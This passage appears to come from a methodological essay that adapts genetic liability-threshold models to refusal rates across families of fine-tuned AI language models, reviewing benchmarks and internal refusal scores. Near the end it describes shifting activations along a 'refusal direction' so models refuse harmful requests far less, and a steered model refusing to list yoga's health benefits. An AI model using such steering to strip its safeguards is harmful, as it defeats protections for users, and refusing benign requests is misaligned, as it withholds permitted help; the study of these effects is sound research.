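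De Villemereuil and colleagues illustrate the scales with first-year survival in 3,814 Soay lambs born on the Scottish island of St Kilda. In their model, which used a logit link, about 79% of single females survived, compared with 37% of twin males. The model assumed that both groups had the same genetic variance on the latent scale. Because baseline survival differed, the genetic variance on the observed scale was nearly twice as high for twin males (0.011) as for single females (0.006).

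They also distinguish a lamb's probability of surviving from whether it survived. Heritability was 0.112 for the probability and 0.047 for the outcome, because the outcome also depends heavily on chance. Each lamb's first-year survival can be observed only once, but a researcher can give a model thousands of requests and measure its probability of refusing quite closely. A heritability computed from models' refusal rates would therefore be more like the heritability of survival probability, and converting it with the Dempster-Lerner formula would be a mistake.

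### Birth weights and cattle

We can't observe liability for most diseases, but we can for a few traits. In the 1950s Hans Grüneberg studied mice that lacked a third molar. Tooth size varied continuously, and the smaller the tooth tended to be, the more likely it was to be missing. *An Empirical Simulation of Quasi-Continuous Inheritance Using Human Birthweight Data* (Trimble, 1971) describes this work and a more direct test of Falconer's method. Trimble took birthweights from hospital records, applied the method using only which babies were beyond some threshold, and checked its answer against the real measurements.

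Trimble took 412,100 birth weights from British Columbia, grouped by family, and set a threshold at each of 24 weights in turn, counting babies beyond it as affected. Trimble then used Falconer's formula to estimate a regression coefficient from the incidence among all babies and among the siblings of affected babies, and compared it with the coefficient calculated directly from the weights. When about 1% of babies or fewer were affected, the estimate was off by 20% to 25% for very heavy babies and by more for very light ones.

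Birth weights aren't quite normally distributed. There are too many very light babies, partly because a baby can be born very early but not very late. Trimble tried five scales, and none made the distribution normal, though the formula worked better where the fit was closer. Trimble therefore didn't consider this a critical test of the method, but still called its usefulness "extremely questionable," since few biological traits are likely to be much closer to normal than birth weight.

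This conclusion seems too strong. With 412,100 records, even a trivial departure from normality is statistically significant, and Falconer did not require liability to be normal in natural units such as grams. But one of Trimble's results is a problem for the model. If siblings' weights had a joint normal distribution on some scale, every threshold should give nearly the same coefficient. The correlation between siblings' weights was 0.45, for which Falconer's formula should give about 0.48 with the threshold at the average and about 0.41 with 1% affected. Trimble's coefficients were instead lowest near the average and rose to about 0.3 among light babies and 0.5 among heavy ones. Changing the scale cannot fix this, because it does not change any incidence. Birth order may be part of the cause, since later children tend to be heavier than their older siblings.

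A similar exercise in Campbell's 1969 thesis, which Trimble cites, went better. Campbell used the number of ridges in people's fingerprints, a trait that many genes influence additively, and counted people with no ridges as affected. A threshold model in which risk rises gradually fit the family data well.

Cattle breeders want to know whether using the liability scale would change their choice of bulls. Campos, De Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of linear and threshold models for genetic evaluation of morphological defects*, examined seven defects in Nellore beef cattle, using records from more than 180,000 animals in Brazil. For each defect, they fitted a threshold model and a linear model, which treats the 0s and 1s as ordinary measurements. They then counted how many bulls ranked in the top tenth under both models.

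| Defect | Incidence | Heritability, liability scale | Same, converted to observed scale | Heritability, linear model | Bulls on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depigmentation | 6.2% | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 106 of 134 |
| Feet and legs | 7.4% | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 24 of 99 |
| Muzzle | 5.1% | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 74 of 105 |
| Loin | 4.8% | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 65 of 81 |
| Hump | 5.6% | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 47 of 64 |
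| Jaw | 4.2% | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 31 of 47 |
| Navel | 4.8% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 17 of 22 |

The liability heritabilities look several times larger, but most of the difference disappears after conversion. The two models also ranked animals similarly, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.94. Campos and colleagues conclude that the linear model is a practical alternative because it is easier to compute. The exception is feet and legs, where the models agreed on only 24 of the 99 best bulls. This is hard to reconcile with the reported rank correlation of 0.94 among the best bulls for the same defect.

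These comparisons were an easy case for the linear model because each involved only one defect with one overall incidence. Changing the scale then has little effect on the ranking. Likewise, the probit never changes the order of AI models on a single benchmark, so percentages are fine for ranking them. The choice of scale matters more for comparing the sizes of differences, or for comparing heritabilities between groups with different incidences, and the cattle study tested neither.

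### Different causes, same percentages

By the 1970s the threshold model had some harsh critics. Wray and Visscher quote one description of it as "tautological" and "providing no testable hypotheses." The critics had a point about the simplest version, which has two unknowns and is fitted to two numbers. Some threshold on a normal curve will match any incidence exactly, and some correlation between relatives' liabilities will usually match any higher incidence among relatives. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that liability is normally distributed.

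Falconer's choice of scale does not guarantee that the joint distribution of relatives' liabilities is normal, and this is the assumption that failed for Trimble's birth weights. The argument that liability is the sum of many small causes supports normality better, and it may not require very many causes. In Yengo's lecture, four genes with two variants each produce nine levels of liability with a single peak in the middle, and Yengo considers the assumption suitable for anything with "more than a few genes."

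A few large causes can nevertheless produce the same percentages as many small ones. Here are three ways to get a disease that affects 1% of people and 5% of patients' full siblings:

| Cause | Half-siblings affected | Identical twins affected |
|---|---|---|
| Many small genetic effects, with heritability 0.56 | 2.4% | 16% |
| One dominant gene, which 11% of people carry and which makes 1 in 11 carriers ill | 3.0% | 9% |
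| A hazard in one home in five, which gives every child there a 5% risk | 5% if raised together, 1% if not | 5% |

Falconer's formula gives a heritability of 0.51 in all three cases, even though genes have nothing to do with the last one. We therefore can't determine from the two incidences whether a disease is one of the single-gene diseases that Falconer excluded. In a lineage of AI models, one editing step that removes most refusals could act like the gene, and shared safety training like the hazard.

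The last two columns suggest a remedy, which is to study more kinds of relatives. In 1971 John James showed that, whatever the causes of a disease, the incidence among relatives is

K_R = K + cov/K

where cov is the covariance between the 0/1 records of the two relatives. A single gene and a combination of many genes imply different patterns of covariance across twins, siblings and half-siblings, so in principle family data can separate them. Modern studies use this partly as a consistency check. For example, *Familial co-aggregation and shared heritability* (2025), a study of national health registers covering three generations, estimates heritability separately from different kinds of relatives to see whether the answers agree.

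In practice the differences can be too small to detect. Trimble describes a 1970 analysis in which Morton and colleagues fitted three models of inheritance to eight human traits. Four traits fit none of the models, and other studies had already found that rare recessive genes caused some of the cases. The other four, including pyloric stenosis and club-foot, fit Falconer's model best but were also compatible with the other models. Morton and colleagues concluded that inferring the genetic basis of such traits might be practically impossible.

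DNA data have since provided evidence unavailable from family records. Wray and Visscher report that a decade of genomic studies agreed with a model of many small genetic effects for most common diseases. This is good evidence for one of the liability-threshold model's main assumptions in human disease, but it doesn't carry over to AI models, where nobody has shown that many small influences determine refusal.

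Shared environment is harder to dismiss. In Trimble's data, doubling the correlation of 0.45 between siblings' birth weights would give a heritability of 90%. But an earlier study by Robson attributed only 18% of the variance to the baby's own genes. It attributed another 20% to the mother's genes and 32% to the environment she provided, both of which siblings largely share. The sibling estimate would thus be about five times too high, and no choice of scale would correct it.

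Selective recruitment can add to the problem by making a disease look more heritable. *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability* (2013) points out that a study is more likely to include two affected siblings than two affected cousins, so it treats its own liability-scale estimates as upper bounds.

Researchers can separate the effect of shared environment from that of genes only if some pairs of relatives share more or less of their environment than their genetic relatedness would suggest. Speed and Evans developed a method for this, TetraHer, and applied it to 229 diagnoses among 32,710 pairs of relatives in UK Biobank. They found no significant effect of shared environment on any diagnosis. For height, however, a similar method attributed 10% of the variance to shared environment, and the result was highly significant. Height is a continuous measurement and provides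 much more information per person than a diagnosis, so effects of a similar size could have gone unnoticed in the diagnoses.

### Two thresholds

Reich, James and Morris proposed a better test in 1972 for the many diseases that have mild and severe forms. If both forms come from the same liability, people past a lower threshold have the mild form and people past a higher one have the severe form. The model then has three unknowns (two thresholds and the correlation between relatives). A table of sibling pairs, with each sibling classed as healthy, mildly affected or severely affected, provides five independent numbers, which leaves two for testing the model's predictions.

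For example, suppose that 1% of people have the severe form and another 9% have the mild form. The thresholds are then at 2.33 and 1.28. If 5% of the siblings of severe cases also have the severe form, the correlation in liability is about 0.28, as in the earlier example. Everything else in this table follows from the model:

| Group | Severe form | Either form |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 1% | 10% |
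| Siblings of severe cases | 5% | 29% |
| Siblings of mild cases | 2.6% | 20% |

Suppose instead that the two forms are separate diseases that look alike. Siblings of severe cases would have the mild form about as often as anyone else, so only about 14% of them would have either form, rather than 29%. Siblings of mild cases would have the severe form at the ordinary rate of 1%, rather than 2.6%. A study of a few hundred families could distinguish 14% from 29%, but distinguishing 1% from 2.6% would require a much larger study.

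Ruling out a single gene is harder, because one gene could also cause both forms. Reich and colleagues worked out when family data could separate the two explanations. According to Wray and Visscher, the method is most useful when the mild form is much more common than the severe one, and identical twins are especially informative because they share all non-additive genetic effects. Even if the data passed the test, that would not show that the resemblance between relatives is genetic, because a shared environment can also shift liability and change the rates of both forms.

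## A threshold model of refusal for a family of models

Falconer's method uses one yes-or-no record per person. A language model produces one every time it answers a request, so a single benchmark yields thousands. Before applying liability to a lineage of models, we have to decide what corresponds to a person and how to account for the requests. The equation proposed here combines standard parts from genetics and statistics. No published study appears to have fitted the whole equation to refusal, though several have fitted parts of it. The variances in the worked examples are invented.

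### What counts as an individual

Treating each answer as an individual, and the model as the group it belongs to, works better than treating each model as an individual, because refusal isn't an all-or-none trait of a model. A model that refuses 97% of harmful requests, for example, neither has the trait nor lacks it.

Sewall Wright's inbred guinea pigs are a closer precedent for this than Falconer's patients, because each strain had its own incidence of extra toes. According to *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance*, researchers have since found many other traits that appear in a characteristic share of an inbred rodent strain. Felsenstein (2005) recounts in *Using the quantitative genetic threshold model for inferences between and within species* that Wright crossed the strains and tried to explain the results by inferring each strain's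 mean liability. We can likewise try to infer the mean liability of a model's answers from its refusal rate.

Models differ from the guinea pigs in their environment. Each guinea pig had its own position in the uterus, but all the models on a benchmark receive the same requests. Two unrelated models may both refuse a request because it is blatantly harmful, so the equation needs a separate term for the request.

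### The refusal equation

For one answer by one model to one request, let the liability to refuse be

L = μ + b + f + q + w + e

The model refuses if L is above 0. The terms are:

- μ, the average liability over all the models and requests.
- b, the effect of the base model, which every model derived from it inherits.
- f, the effect of fine-tuning, which is particular to one derived model.
- q, the effect of the request, which is the same for every model.
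- w, the interaction between model and request. It is positive if this model is more likely to refuse this request than b, f and q would suggest.
- e, sampling noise. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

Assume that every term after μ is independent of the others and has a normal distribution with a mean of 0. For any one model, b and f are fixed numbers, and only q, w and e change from answer to answer. Their sum is normal with variance

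s² = Var(q) + Var(w) + Var(e)

The model refuses whenever this sum is greater than −(μ + b + f), so its refusal rate on the benchmark is

Φ((μ + b + f)/s)

The probit of the rate is (μ + b + f)/s. The equation is useful mainly because the effects of the base model and fine-tuning add up in probits but not in percentages.

The probit also depends on the benchmark. Harder requests lower μ, and a wider mixture of requests raises s. If two models' liabilities differ by 1, their rates differ by one probit on a benchmark where s is 1 and by half a probit where s is 2. Probits from different benchmarks are therefore in different units, even for the same models.

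The formula also fails if the request effects are far from normally distributed. Suppose half of a benchmark consists of blatant requests with q near +2 and half of clever jailbreaks with q near −2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. A model whose other terms add up to 0 refuses 50% of the whole set. Three successive one-unit increases in its liability would raise its overall probit by 0.20, 0.48 and 0.74. Analyzing the two halves separately solves the problem.

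### Heritability of an answer and of a model

Suppose Var(b) = 0.6, Var(f) = 0.4, and the variances of q, w and e add up to 1. The liability of a single answer then has a total variance of 2, of which the base model contributes 0.6, so heritability per answer is 0.6/2 = 0.3. A model's mean liability has a variance of 1, because requests and sampling noise average out, so heritability per model is 0.6/1 = 0.6.

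Both figures are correct. The 0.3 measures how much the choice of base model affects whether a particular request is refused, and the 0.6 measures how much it affects a model's overall tendency to refuse. Only the per-answer figure depends on the mixture of requests. If a more varied benchmark raised s² to 4, heritability per answer would fall to 0.12, while heritability per model would stay at 0.6.

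Heritability also differs between single answers and the models' refusal rates. Suppose that the models refuse 95% of requests on average. The Dempster-Lerner formula converts the per-answer heritability of 0.3 to about 0.07 on the scale of 0s and 1s. To find the heritability of the models' rates, we need the method of de Villemereuil and colleagues, who show that an individual's probability and its observed outcome have the same inherited variance but different total variances. Here the inherited variance is 0.0032. Dividing it by the variance of single answers (0.0475) gives 0.07, and dividing it by the variance of the models' rates (0.0097) gives 0.33.

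| Unit | Heritability, liability scale | Heritability, 0/1 records or percentages |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| One model | 0.60 | 0.33 |

One set of models thus has four heritabilities, from 0.07 to 0.60, so researchers need to name the unit as well as the scale.

The average of 95% is also misleading, because with these variances the typical model refuses 99% of requests, and a minority of models that refuse much less often lower the average.

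Falconer's own procedure would also work on single answers. If we picked a failure to refuse at random and looked at how a sibling (another fine-tune of the same base model) answered some other request, the sibling would fail to refuse 14.3% of the time, compared with 5% for models in general. Falconer's formula gives a correlation of 0.28 from these percentages, and the version with corrected variance gives the true value, 0.30. We don't need to double the correlation, as geneticists do for human siblings, because fine-tunes inherit all of b.

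The two requests have to be different, because a shared request makes the models' liabilities more alike, as a shared home can for human siblings. If Var(q) is 0.5, the liabilities of two siblings answering the same request have a correlation of 0.55, and those of two unrelated models answering the same request have a correlation of 0.25. Subtracting the second correlation from the first gives 0.30 again. Siblings might also inherit part of w, their weaknesses to particular jailbreaks, which would make the difference larger.

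### Siblings near the ceiling

A hypothetical parent with a probit of 3 refuses 99.87% of requests, or 99.9% after rounding. One of its fine-tunes is half a probit more inclined to refuse, and another is half a probit less inclined. A second parent refuses 50% of requests and has two fine-tunes with the same half-probit differences.

| Parent's rate | Lower sibling | Higher sibling | Gap (points) | Ratio of failures to refuse |
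|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.87% | 99.38% | 99.98% | 0.6 | 27 |
| 50% | 30.9% | 69.1% | 38 | 2.2 |

As with the one-probit losses earlier, the siblings are equally far apart on the liability scale in both families, but the first family looks much more stable when we compare percentages and much more variable when we compare the ratio of failures.

The curve also distorts averages. Suppose fine-tuning raises liability as often as it lowers it, and its effects have a variance of 0.4, as before. The children of the 99.87% parent would refuse 99.44% of requests on average, so the average failure rate would rise fourfold, from 0.13% to 0.56%. The children of the 50% parent would still average 50%. A safe model's refusal rate can fall much further than it can rise, so an average decline in refusal after fine-tuning is not enough to show that fine-tuning tends to reduce liability. To show that, we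 would have to average the probits or, better, fit the equation to the individual answers.

### Estimating the effects

The simplest estimator regresses the derived models' probits on their parents' probits. A fine-tune, unlike a child, starts as a complete copy of one parent, so under the refusal equation the slope should be 1. The intercept shows the average effect of fine-tuning, and the share of the derived models' variance that the regression explains is the heritability per model (0.6 in the example).

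A slope below 1 could mean that fine-tuning pulls all models toward a common level of refusal. It could also be an artifact of measurement error in the parents' refusal rates. With 1,000 independent answers, the standard error of a probit is 0.04 at a refusal rate of 50% but 0.30 at 99.9%, so lineages whose parents almost always refuse would need far more data for the same precision.

Neither this regression nor a comparison of siblings can separate inheritance from the effects of similar changes that developers make to different models. Such changes can be very consistent. For example, 84% of the license changes that Laufer and colleagues recorded on Hugging Face follow a single ordering of licenses.

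A crossed design solves this by applying the same fine-tuning recipes to several base models and repeating each combination with different random seeds. Say that the fine-tuning variance of 0.4 consists of 0.3 for the recipe and 0.1 for the seed. The expected correlations between models' probits are then:

| Pair of models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same base, same recipe, different seed ("twins") | 0.9 |
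| Same base, different recipes | 0.6 |
| Different bases, same recipe | 0.3 |
| Different bases, different recipes | 0 |

If nearly all the fine-tunes of a base model in a public repository had used the same recipe, a researcher who compared only siblings would estimate heritability at 0.9 instead of 0.6.

Even a well-run crossed experiment may not measure heritability in the geneticist's sense. *Machine Zygote* (2026) describes simulated agents that inherit from two parents. The experiment crossed four mothers with four fathers in every combination, with 40 offspring per pair. The parents accounted for roughly 36% to 53% of the variance in five traits, such as speed and turning bias. The paper explains that this fraction is not a heritability, partly because the founders were a fixed set rather than a sample from a breeding population. For the same reason, results from an experiment on four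 well-known base models would apply only to those four.

Sampling more base models also makes the estimate of Var(b) more precise. If a researcher tests 100 fine-tunes of five base models, the estimate depends on only five values, and its standard error is about 70% of the true variance. Adding fine-tunes of the same five models would hardly reduce that error, but using 50 base models would reduce it to about 20%.

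The most flexible estimator is a probit mixed model, fitted to individual answers with random effects for the base model, the derived model, the request and the combination of derived model and request. The software fixes the variance of the sampling noise at 1 and estimates the other variances in those units. The choice of unit doesn't affect the heritabilities, because each is a ratio. Researchers would need several answers from each model to the same request to tell w from e.

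### Published models of refusal

Several studies have fitted regressions that contain parts of this model. The closest in form is *PowerBench* (2026), which studies requests that would shift power from one group to another. Its regressions include random effects for the model and for the prompt. Some also let the effect of a request's features differ from model to model, which captures part of w. None of the regressions has a term for the base model, so they cannot be used to estimate how much of the variation between models is inherited. That term would be easy to add with enough related models in the sample.

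*RefusalBench* (2026) uses a logistic regression to analyze refusals of biological research prompts. It reports a between-prompt variance of 0.405 on the log-odds scale and attributes 2.2% of the total variance in outcomes to the prompt. That percentage depends heavily on the scale. If prompts and the logistic model's built-in noise were the only sources of variation, 0.405 would be 11% of the variance in liability.

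*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) uses logistic regression to predict false refusals from the persona in the prompt, the task, the phrasing and the model. The model mattered most. Relative to Llama-2-13B, two Qwen models each had a coefficient of −19.34, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about four billionths. No experiment of ordinary size could measure a ratio that small. These models probably almost never refused, in which case any large negative coefficient would fit the data about equally well. Treating the models as random draws from a distribution would pull such estimates toward those of the other models.

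*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published design, a twin study that analyzes rates rather than liabilities.

### Lineages as evolutionary trees

The refusal equation covers one round of fine-tuning. A fine-tune of a fine-tune inherits the earlier f along with b, so some related models share more than others. Evolutionary biologists face the same problem with species, and Felsenstein adapted the threshold model to handle it.

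In that version, each species has a mean liability that changes randomly along the branches of the evolutionary tree, following Brownian motion. Individuals vary around the species mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is at 0. The share of individuals with the trait therefore depends on the species mean in the same way that a model's refusal rate depends on its mean liability.

Variance builds up along a branch in proportion to its length, and two species share the variance that built up before their lines split. The earlier example corresponds to a shared branch of length 0.6 followed by separate branches of length 0.4, which gives siblings a correlation of 0.6. If a developer then fine-tunes one sibling in two different ways, each adding a branch of length 0.4, the two new models each have a total variance of 1.4 and share 1.0 of it. Their correlation with each other is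 therefore 0.71, and each has a correlation of 0.51 with the other sibling.

The tree model also predicts when a trait is likely to reverse. In the simpler models that biologists often use, a species jumps between having a trait and lacking it, and the chance of jumping back is always the same. In the threshold model, a species that has just crossed the threshold can easily cross back, but one that crossed long ago has probably moved too far away. Felsenstein said only that this property "feels" right. Researchers could test it in AI models, where it implies that further fine-tuning should restore refusal more easily in a model whose refusal rate has just dropped below 50% than in one whose rate is 1%.

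Some of the assumptions fit AI lineages poorly:

- Brownian motion has no preferred direction, but developers often push models in a particular direction. Revell, Alencar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking a flexible set of phylogenetic models*, describe a version with a trend. If all the species on a tree are equally far from the root, no one can separate the trend from the ancestor's starting value.
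- Felsenstein holds the variation within each species constant. This would fail if fine-tuning made a model's answers more erratic.
- Biologists can get branch lengths from DNA. Nobody knows what the length of a fine-tuning branch should be, although the amount of training is a natural guess.
- Lineages that contain merges aren't trees. A mixed model can handle them if researchers specify how much each pair of models shares, but they would have to check that merging two models really averages their liabilities.

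AI lineages are easier to study than biological ones in one respect, because the ancestors often still exist. Biologists need methods such as the one in *Ancestral character estimation under the threshold model* to estimate the liabilities of extinct species, but an AI researcher can usually download the base model and test it. Testing it would also reveal any trend along the lineage.

Sample size is a bigger worry. In a later paper, Felsenstein pointed out that a tree of 100 species provides only 99 independent comparisons, even for traits that biologists can measure exactly. The estimated correlation between two unrelated traits would then have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Recording only a yes or a no for each species loses more information, and in simulations with 100 species, Felsenstein's program could determine little more than whether a correlation was positive or negative. Collecting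 thousands of answers per model would avoid most of the loss from yes-or-no data, but it would not create more independent lineages.

Software for such analyses already exists. For example, *phytools 2.0*, a package for the statistical language R, can reconstruct ancestral states under the threshold model. Calculating the probability of the data is difficult because it requires integrating over the unknown liabilities of every species at once. Felsenstein did this by random sampling, and *Efficient recycled algorithms for quantitative trait models on phylogenies* (2015) introduced a faster method and applied it to a tree of 839 plant species.

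Revell and colleagues divide the liability scale into many small steps, which makes the calculation much easier. They simulated threshold traits with up to four states on trees of 200 species and compared the threshold model with two models in which traits jump between states. Although the threshold model had generated the data, it fit best in only 78% of the simulations.

They also introduce a "semi-threshold" model for traits that biologists can measure only within a range, such as fractions between 0 and 1. Outside that range, liability continues to change without visible effect. This model might suit refusal rates near 100%, where a benchmark of a few hundred requests cannot distinguish a very safe model from an extremely safe one.

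### Models trained on their own output

Researchers have applied quantitative genetics to one kind of AI lineage, a chain in which each model learns from its predecessor's output. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on a set of pictures, had it generate a new set, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original generator on those. After a few rounds, the images had badly deteriorated. The guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows its prompt, influenced the deterioration most. Images became harsh and oversaturated at high settings and blurry at low ones.

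Yoon and colleagues treated the amount of fine detail in an image as an inherited trait and the guidance scale as a form of selective breeding. They used the breeder's equation,

R = h² × S

where S is how far the selected parents are above the average of their generation, and R is how far the next generation's average rises. They then showed that if each generation descends only from individuals in a fixed part of the distribution, the average eventually moves by a constant amount per generation while the variance settles at a fixed value. Treating a high guidance scale as breeding from the top 5% of images, and a low one as breeding from the bottom 30%, reproduced the changes in fine detail over six rounds.

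This is encouraging but limited evidence. Yoon and colleagues chose 5% to represent the guidance scale, without actually selecting the top 5% of images. A good fit therefore shows that the equation can describe the changes, but not that selection causes them. Their individuals are also images rather than models, and fine detail is a continuous trait with no threshold.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a yes-or-no preference through chains of language models. The first model in each chain was fine-tuned to prefer owls and then wrote 30,000 lists of numbers. A fresh copy of the same base model trained on the lists that passed a filter and then wrote its own lists, and the process repeated for ten generations. In the refusal equation, b would be constant along such a chain, and only some part of f would pass from one model to the next.

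The refusal rate in a chain like this could fall unevenly even if the shift in liability shrank by the same proportion each generation. Suppose that a base model refuses 2.3% of some kind of request, that fine-tuning raises its liability by four probits, and that each generation keeps 80% of the previous generation's shift. The refusal rate would start at 97.7% and fall to 88.5%, 71.2%, 51.9% and 35.9%. The shift shrinks by a fifth each time, but the refusal rate falls by about 9, 17, 19 and 16 percentage points, so the decay appears to speed up and then slow down.

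### The parallel-shift test

The refusal equation cannot fit every set of rates, and it makes a prediction that could easily prove false. If fine-tuning changes only f, it shifts the liability of every answer by the same amount, so the refusal rates for easy and hard requests should change by the same number of probits. Easy requests here are plainly harmful ones that the model nearly always refuses, and hard ones are disguised so that it often answers them.

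Suppose that a model refuses 99.4% of easy requests and 69.1% of hard ones. Here are four things that fine-tuning might do:

| Effect of fine-tuning | Easy requests | Hard requests | Probits lost, easy | Probits lost, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers liability by 1 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lowers the log-odds by 1.61 | 97.0% | 30.9% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Turns one refusal in ten into an answer at random | 89.4% | 62.2% | 1.25 | 0.19 |
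| Weakens refusal of hard requests only | 99.4% | 30.9% | 0 | 1.00 |

In the first row, fine-tuning had the same underlying effect on hard and easy requests, even though the hard ones lose 38 points and the easy ones lose 6. The percentages alone would suggest that it mainly damaged the model's resistance to disguised requests. *Conceptualizing the evolutionary quantitative genetics of phenological life‐history events* (Reid and Acker, 2022) warns that analyzing the observed values of a threshold trait directly can lead to the same mistake, making genes appear to have different effects in different environments even when they don't.

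With 1,000 requests of each kind, the difference between the two probit losses would have a standard error of about 0.17, which is small enough to distinguish the first row from the last two. But the second row differs from the first by only about two standard errors, so the test would often fail to show whether the shift is constant in probits or in log-odds.

The test also requires the easy and hard sets to have the same s. If the hard requests were twice as varied, a drop of 1 in liability would cost them only half a probit, and a true parallel shift would appear to fail. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that can avoid this problem. The study compares a model's answers to the same requests with and without an image, and calculates

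log((a + 0.5)/(b + 0.5))

separately within each set of requests. Here a is the number of requests that the model answered without the image but refused with it, and b is the number for which the reverse happened. If the image adds a constant to the log-odds of refusing every request, and the two answers are otherwise independent, the expected ratio of a to b is the same for every request, however hard it is. The spread of difficulty then drops out. The same calculation would work for a parent and its fine-tune, although any difference between their values of w would make it less exact.

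Across many models, the same test is whether the extra difficulty of disguised requests over plain ones varies by model. *PowerBench* already lets some effects of request features vary by model. If that variation were close to zero, one number per model would be enough to describe its liability across the benchmark. If it were large, researchers would do better to treat refusing plain requests and refusing disguised ones as two traits, each with its own heritability, and they would also have to estimate the correlation between them.

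## Continuous measures of refusal taken inside models

Falconer could only infer people's liability from who fell ill. Researchers who have a model's parameters can also examine the numbers it computes before it produces its first word, and some of these numbers correlate with refusal. If one of them behaves like a liability, we could use it to compare a base model with its fine-tunes even when they all refuse every harmful request on a benchmark.

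### The log-odds of a refusal opening

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Chat models begin most refusals with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry," so the probability of these openings roughly indicates how likely the model is to refuse.

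Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, turned this into a score, because generating and checking thousands of full answers takes a lot of computing. For each family of models, they listed the tokens that most often open a refusal, added up the probabilities of those tokens to get P, and calculated

score = ln(P/(1 − P))

They chose log-odds to spread out the values near 0 and 1.

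If a model refuses whenever its first token is on the list, picking that token at random is equivalent to adding noise to the score and refusing when the total is above 0. The noise has the logistic distribution that the logit link assumes, so in the refusal equation the score is everything in the liability except the sampling noise, e. This equivalence is only algebra, since we can write any probability as log-odds. The score is evidence of a liability only if it also predicts something beyond the first token, such as whether the full answer is a refusal.

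The size of the noise also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. If there are only two tokens to choose from, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the noise disappears. The threshold still isn't exactly 0, however. If a refusal opening has a probability of 40% and two other tokens have 30% each, the score is −0.4 and the model still refuses.

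*Steering to Say No* (2026) applies the same kind of score to models that take images as well as text. Its scores are much higher for questions outside a model's permitted subjects than for questions within them, and the paper uses the score to detect shifts that a refusal rate would not show.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a hidden refusal score that is closer to Falconer's liability. It gives the refusal rate as 1 − Φ(τ), where τ is a threshold. It also estimates how strongly the hidden score is associated with wrong answers, a measure that closely resembles Pearson's tetrachoric correlation. The paper applies this liability model of refusal to factual questions rather than harmful requests, and it infers the hidden score from answers instead of measuring it inside the AI model.

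### How well the scores track refusals

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, measured the log-probability of one fixed refusal sentence after each of two versions of 658 prompts. None of the second versions drew a detectable refusal. The sentence's average natural-log probability was −24.50 after the first versions and −8.37 after the second. It was therefore roughly 10 million times as likely after the second version, but its probability was still only about 1 in 4,300. The sentence was more likely after the second version in 99.7% of the pairs.

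A threshold model allows for hidden differences like this. However, the researchers chose the second versions because those versions raised this score, so ordinary prompts may differ much less. About 10 of the 16 units come from the sentence's first token, "I," which also opens many helpful answers, and nearly all the rest come from "can't."

In a better test from the same paper, Wang and colleagues prepared four versions of 100 prompts, each version making the refusal sentence more likely than the last, and counted how often the model refused. The last two columns below come from fitting straight lines to the paper's four pairs of numbers and are not in the paper itself.

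| Mean log-probability per token | Observed refusal rate | Straight line in probits | Straight line in percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.19 | 6% | 5% | −1% |
| −0.89 | 18% | 21% | 26% |
| −0.58 | 49% | 54% | 54% |
| −0.26 | 88% | 85% | 82% |

The line in probits fits about as well as we could expect with 100 prompts per version, while the line in percentages predicts an impossible negative rate. This mildly supports the liability model, but four points from one model are weak evidence, and a line in log-odds fits about equally well. The comparison is also between prompts, so it doesn't show that the score can measure differences between a parent and its fine-tunes.

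Other results are less encouraging. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) collected a small Llama model's full answers to 11,000 prompts and labeled each as a refusal or not. Their score was the log-probability that the model would open with "I can't," as it does in about 88% of its refusals. On a balanced sample, the score had an AUROC of 0.764, meaning that a randomly chosen refused prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen answered prompt about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, their averages would be only about one standard deviation apart, and even the best cutoff would misclassify about 31% of the prompts.

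The probability of "I can't" predicted individual refusals poorly, probably in part because Habibi and colleagues counted several kinds of answer as refusals, including those that redirect the user or decline only part of the request. These needn't begin with "I can't." The score did much better on average. Its mean was 63.1% in a set of 2,500 harmful prompts, and the model refused 62.7% of harmful prompts overall. An internal score might therefore estimate a model's refusal rate well but predict poorly which requests it refuses.

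Habibi and colleagues predicted the log-probability of "I can't" from 75 internal features. The cutoff that best separated refusals from other answers was usually near −28, far below the −0.7 we would expect, which corresponds to a 50% chance of "I can't". They attribute this to low log-probabilities even among refused prompts. But that is hard to reconcile with a mean probability of 63%, so the lack of an intercept in their regression may partly explain the low cutoff.

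Scores based on wording can also mislead when we compare a parent with its fine-tune, because fine-tuning can change how a model phrases its refusals. Suppose nearly all of the parent's refusals begin with "I can't," but only 1 in 100 of the fine-tune's do. The log-probability of "I can't" falls by about 4.6, even if the model refuses as often as before. A list of openings helps only if researchers update it for each derived model.

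### One refusal direction or several

Researchers can also look for a liability inside the model, before the model writes its response. At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and any new request's position along it is a single number.

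They found such a direction in all 13 chat models they tested. Shifting a model's activations along it changed refusal as changing a liability should. When they shifted Google's Gemma 7B toward refusal, for instance, it declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Shifting activations the other way made models refuse harmful requests much less often.

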